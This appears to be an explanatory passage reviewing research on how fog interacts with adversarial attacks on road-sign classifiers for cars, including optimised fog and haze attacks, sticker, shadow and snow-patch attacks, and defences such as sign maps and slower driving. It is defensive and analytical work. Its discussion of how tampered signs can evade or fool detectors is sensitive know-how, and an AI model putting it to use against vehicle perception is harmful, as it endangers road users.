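Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, compared several ways of training an image classifier. They tested it on CIFAR-10 pictures with 15 artificial distortions, each at five strengths. One classifier learned from ordinary pictures, one from pictures with random noise and one through adversarial training. Another learned with AutoAugment, which applies a varied mix of changes to the training pictures. The researchers removed its brightness and contrast changes because the test contains the same distortions. The table shows the share of pictures that each classifier got right:

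| Training | Clean | Random noise ("shot noise") | Glass blur | Low contrast | Fog | Average of 15 distortions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.3% | 67.7% | 56.8% | 82.3% | 90.0% | 77.3% |
| With noise | 93.7% | 92.3% | 80.5% | 57.0% | 71.9% | 82.9% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 82.8% | 80.2% | 77.0% | 72.6% | 81.0% |
| AutoAugment | 96.9% | 78.3% | 76.2% | 95.3% | 94.6% | 86.1% |

Noise training and adversarial training both raised average accuracy but lowered accuracy in fog by 17 to 18 points. The adversarially trained model was already 9 points less accurate than the ordinary model on clean pictures, so fog explains only part of its deficit. Fog lowered its accuracy by another 15 points, compared with 6 for the ordinary model.

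Yin and colleagues explain this by the scale of the patterns in a picture. Suppose the left half of a row of pixels alternates between 100 and 110, and the right half between 150 and 160. The step of 50 between the halves is a broad pattern, and the steps of 10 within each half are a fine one. Random noise of about 10 per pixel hides the fine pattern but barely affects the broad one, so a model trained on noisy pictures learns to rely on broad patterns. If haze then brightens the left half by 50, the broad pattern disappears, and the model has learned to ignore the fine pattern that remains. Adversarial training has a similar effect, because the changes that cause an ordinary model to make mistakes consist largely of fine patterns.

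To test this explanation, the researchers added noise of different scales to the pictures. Both hardened models coped much better with fine noise than the ordinary model did. With the broadest noise, the ordinary model made less than half as many errors as either hardened model. Tests with filtered ImageNet pictures gave similar evidence. A model that received pictures without their broadest patterns got 64.6 per cent right in fog, compared with 57.2 per cent for the ordinary model. Without the finest patterns, accuracy was only 40.3 per cent.

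The explanation is incomplete, though. Yin and colleagues also trained a model on noise with the same mix of broad and fine patterns as fog, and accuracy in the heaviest fog fell from 74.3 to 46.3 per cent. It should have risen if scale were all that mattered. They suspect that models can't easily learn to ignore broad patterns, because these make up most of a natural picture. Training on the other distortions in the test didn't prepare models for fog either, giving 90.6 per cent accuracy, practically the same as ordinary training.

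How far this applies to cars is uncertain. The pictures in the main test measure only 32 by 32 pixels, and the artificial fog is a cloudy pattern that doesn't vary with distance. The adversarial training was also designed for faint changes across the whole picture, whereas Hingun and colleagues trained their sign detectors on patches. We don't yet know whether patch training has the same side effect in fog.

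### Adversarial examples and ordinary errors

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that the two kinds of failure are closely related. If a model makes mistakes on randomly distorted pictures, they say, it is unsurprising that an attacker can find a misclassified picture much closer to the original.

For a model that computes a weighted sum, the relationship is exact. Only one direction of change matters, the one that lowers the score fastest. Random noise with standard deviation σ in every pixel value also has standard deviation σ along that direction. If the model errs on a share μ of the noisy pictures, the distance from the original to the nearest error is

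d = −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For an error rate of 1 per cent, Φ⁻¹(μ) is −2.33, so with σ = 0.1 the nearest error is 0.23 away. A typical noisy picture with 3,072 pixel values is much further from the original, at 0.1 × √3,072, or about 5.5. An attacker who knows the right direction therefore needs a change only about a twenty-fourth as large as the random one.

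Most of the neural networks that Ford and colleagues tested came close to this prediction, even though neural networks are not weighted sums. Adversarial training also made the networks more robust to noise, and noise training made them somewhat more robust to attacks. This suggests that testing a new defence in noise is an easy way to check it. Several published defences that other researchers had already broken gave no improvement in noise, so this test would have given their developers an early warning.

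The formula assumes noise that spreads evenly in all directions, unlike fog. In the paper's tests with the densest fog, the ordinary model classified 76.6 per cent of pictures correctly, compared with 44.2 per cent for the adversarially trained model and 38.0 per cent for one trained with noise. The gaps were much smaller in the lightest fog, where the models scored 94.9, 86.8 and 91.5 per cent respectively. Ford and colleagues have good evidence for a link between attacks and noise, but their results contradict any general claim that robustness to attacks brings robustness to weather.

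Later findings differ on the average effect. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) reports that standard adversarial training can greatly reduce robustness to common distortions, especially fog and low contrast. Universal adversarial training, a variant, slightly improved the average on ImageNet but still caused severe losses on some distortions. *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (2021) disputes the common view that adversarial training damages robustness to such distortions or fails to improve it. Robustness to fog could fall in either case, because a gain on ten kinds of noise and blur can outweigh that loss in the average.

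The loss may be avoidable. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, found that the scales a model is sensitive to depend on its training data, training method and architecture. Adding a term to the loss function shifted this sensitivity and improved accuracy in robustness tests. A developer who hardens a sign recogniser should therefore test it separately in fog instead of relying on an average.

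### Fog as an attack

Researchers have also turned fog into an adversarial example. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) modified a standard program for drawing artificial fog. The program sets the brightness at a few points of a coarse grid, then repeatedly fills in the points between them with the average of their neighbours plus a random amount. The researchers used a gradient search to replace the random amounts with values chosen to mislead the classifier. Random fog barely affected the classifiers, but the optimised fog led them to make errors with high confidence.

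One study measured how well adversarial training against one kind of attack protects a model from others, including fog. It scored each model by comparing its accuracy under an attack with the best accuracy achieved by training against that same attack, where 100 means the two are equal. Training against small changes to all pixels raised the average score over six unfamiliar attacks from 14.0 to 50.7. The score improved substantially for every attack except fog. The training also lowered accuracy on clean pictures from 86.7 to 76.8 per cent.

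Models that train on the fog attack can learn to resist it. The best one still got 64.7 per cent of pictures right at the highest strength tested. AugMix, which trains on random mixtures of simple image changes and uses no attacks, raised the score against the fog attack from 15.8 to 28.6 and the average from 13.2 to 23.2. These gains against attacks are modest, but accuracy on clean pictures rose slightly instead of falling as it usually does.

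The fog in this attack ignores distance. *AdvHaze* (Gao, Guo and colleagues, 2021) instead uses the fog equation, with distances estimated from the photograph. In one version, the attacker can adjust only the overall density and brightness of the haze, within set limits. In the other, both can vary across the image, though a filter keeps the changes smooth. On ImageNet, the uniform haze fooled four classifiers in only 3 to 9 per cent of cases, while the uneven haze fooled them in 96 to almost 100 per cent. In one example, the uneven haze made a classifier label a lakeside as an alp. Haze designed for one classifier fooled the others in 20 to 46 per cent of cases.

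The low success rate of the uniform haze shows how much the attack depends on controlling the pattern. Real fog can be patchy, but no attacker can set its density separately along each line of sight from a moving camera. A person with a fog machine could hide a sign but couldn't hold a computed pattern in the air. The values of β in this experiment can't be converted into visibility, because the distance estimates have no fixed scale in metres. Both studies are useful as severe tests of a classifier, but they provide little evidence of how often natural fog would cause the same errors, and neither tested a road sign detector.

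### What happens to a tampered sign in fog

Suppose a sticker changes the brightness of part of a sign by δ. In the fog equation, the sign's own brightness R becomes R + δ, and the camera records

(R + δ) × t + L × (1 − t).

The recorded change is therefore δ × t. At 30 metres with β = 0.03, t is exp(−0.9), or about 41 per cent, so a sticker 100 steps darker than the surface around it appears 41 steps darker. The contrast of the sign's own markings falls by the same proportion. The 140-step gap between letters and background in the earlier example becomes 57, and the sticker is as prominent relative to the letters as it is without fog.

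In practice, several things can upset this balance, including the camera's noise and rounding. The faint adversarial change described earlier altered each value by about 5 steps. At the limit of visibility, where t is 5 per cent, only a quarter of a step of that change remains, while the letters still differ from the background by 7 steps. Fog could therefore erase a faint pattern before it erases the word, but bold stickers would last about as long as the letters.

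The confidence threshold also matters, because an attack that fails in clear weather can succeed in fog by pushing the score below the threshold. In the weighted-sum model, an untouched stop sign scored 3. If the model's positive and negative weights balance, an even veil adds nothing to the score, and fog with t = 0.41 lowers it to 1.2. With a threshold of 1, the model still detects the sign. If a weak attack lowers the clear-weather score to 1.5, the model detects the tampered sign on a clear day but misses it in fog, where the score is only 0.6. Fog can instead defeat an appearing attack, because a false sign that scores 1.5 in clear weather also drops below the threshold.

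Fog also leaves the car less time to recognise the sign. The earlier calculation for cars that remember signs gave the car a chance to recognise the sign every twentieth of a second over 30 metres. A hiding attack that worked 90 per cent of the time at each chance succeeded on less than 1 per cent of approaches. If fog halves that distance, the figure rises to about 9 per cent. The success rate of an appearing attack that works 10 per cent of the time at each chance falls from 99 to about 91 per cent. These figures assume independent frames, but even without that assumption, fewer chances make hiding easier and appearing harder.

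Some attacks depend on light that fog would disturb. In *Shadows can be Dangerous* (2022), a shadow on a sign made a classifier misread every frame of a video, 96 per cent of them as "speed limit 35". The researchers acknowledge that the method needs strong light, and they used a torch for their indoor tests. Thick fog scatters sunlight so evenly that objects cast hardly any shadow. A projector could still cast an image on a sign, but the fog would weaken it and might make the beam visible.

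### Little evidence on the combination

Researchers have tested sign recognition in haze and attacks on signs in clear air, but have rarely tested the two together. In *CURE-TSR*, Temel, Kwon and colleagues (2017) assembled more than two million pictures of 14 types of sign, from real Belgian streets and a simulator. They added 12 kinds of distortion at five strengths. In the main test, they trained several classifiers on 7,292 clear pictures of real signs and tested them on 3,334 pictures for each distortion at each strength.

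A small neural network stayed fairly stable as the haze thickened, while some older methods declined steadily. Blur did much more harm, and severe lens blur lowered every method's accuracy by at least 27 per cent. The haze results may understate the danger of fog, because each picture was already cropped to the sign, so the network didn't have to find it, and the haze came from video-editing effects that the researchers positioned by hand to suggest depth.

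In one experiment, protection carried over between distortions, though none of them was an attack. When Temel and colleagues added simulator pictures with other distortions but no haze to the training set, the network's accuracy in haze rose by 3.5 points. They think blur and overexposure prepared it for haze, which also softens and washes out a picture.

The related CURE-TSD collection contains whole street videos, so a detector has to find the signs first. *Challenging Environments for Traffic Sign Detection* (2019) uses it to assess detection in bad conditions, including haze. *DFR-TSD* (2020) describes a detector that enhances images affected by rain, snow, haze, a dirty lens or blur before looking for signs. This detector had less haze to learn from than other distortions, because the collection has no simulated haze videos. These benchmarks use untampered signs in bad conditions, so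 good results on them don't show how a detector would handle signs with stickers on them.

*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models* (2017), an earlier version of the paper on stop-sign stickers, lists weather among the conditions that a physical attack has to withstand. But most physical tests vary distance, angle and light. Ji and colleagues photographed their printed signs in daylight from 0.5 to 1.5 metres away. At 1.5 metres, fog with β = 0.03 removes only 4 per cent of the contrast, so repeating the test in such fog would show almost nothing about how fog affects the attack.

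Bad weather can also disguise tampering. *Snowball Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Classification* (2025) places patches of snow where they confuse a classifier but leave the sign readable to people. Drivers expect snow on signs in winter and have no reason to report it. The evaluation altered pictures instead of real signs, so it doesn't show whether real snow would stay in the right places.

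A useful experiment would film genuine and tampered signs from the same approaching car, in clear air and in fog of known density. Without the genuine signs as a control, nobody could tell whether the detector missed a tampered sign in fog because of the tampering or the fog.

### Signs that are easier to recognise

Road authorities could also use the attackers' method to make objects easier to recognise. In *Unadversarial Examples*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) searched for the pattern δ that minimises the loss L(f(x + δ), y), where y is the correct answer. An attacker would maximise this loss. Like the attackers, Salman and colleagues averaged over many simulated views.

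On ImageNet pictures, a patch covering 5 per cent of the area raised accuracy under 15 artificial distortions by an average of 31.7 percentage points, although neither the patch nor the classifier had been prepared for them. In a flight simulator, classifiers recognised models of a plane, a minibus, a ship and a lorry more often when the models were covered with such patterns, including in simulated fog and snow. A simulated drone also landed more reliably in bad weather on a specially patterned pad. In photographs of real objects with printed patches, accuracy rose from 22 to 83 per cent for a toy racing car and from 67 to 83 per cent for a model plane. The tests with printed patches didn't include fog.

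Using this idea on road signs creates a security problem. In the ImageNet test, the program put the patches at random places in the picture, so the classifier may have recognised the patch more than the object. If a pattern on a stop sign works the same way, an attacker could copy it onto a wall and make cars detect a sign there. The pattern also suits a particular model, whereas a sign has to work for many makes of car for years. And fog reduces the contrast of the pattern as much as that of the letters, so the pattern can't help once fog hides the sign completely.

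### Which remedies work for both

Some remedies for fog could help an attacker. Dehazing an image restores the stickers on a tampered sign along with its letters, and the dehazing software can also be attacked. *Fooling the Image Dehazing Models by First Order Gradient* (2023) describes subtle changes to a hazy image that make dehazing networks perform badly, and proposes adversarial training as a defence. The attack alters the digital image, so it would be harder for someone with access only to the sign.

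Lowering the confidence threshold in fog involves a similar conflict. In the example above, a threshold of 0.5 instead of 1 would let the model detect the tampered stop sign that scores 0.6, but it would also let the model accept the false sign with the same score. A car could use the lower threshold only where its map contains a sign, which would help it detect faint genuine signs without making it more likely to accept false ones elsewhere.

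Adding radar or lidar can make a collision less likely when the camera misses a sign, but neither sensor can read the sign.

A map that records the types and locations of road signs can help with both fog and tampering. Temel and colleagues point out that reliable sign recognition is essential unless the car already has this information. If the map contains a stop sign and the camera finds none, the car can stop without working out whether fog or a sticker caused the error. The car still has to determine its own position, and fog can interfere with that if it does so by comparing camera or lidar data with the map.

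Driving more slowly is the simplest measure that can help with both fog and tampered signs. The stickers of Eykholt and colleagues, for example, mostly failed between 5 and 10 metres from the sign. A car at 20 km/h can stop within about 9 metres, so it might still recognise the sign in time. At that distance, fog with β = 0.03 leaves 76 per cent of the contrast. Slowing down would not help against a pattern that hides the sign until the car reaches the stop line, and on a clear day a car has no reason to slow down for a tampered sign unless something else reveals the tampering.
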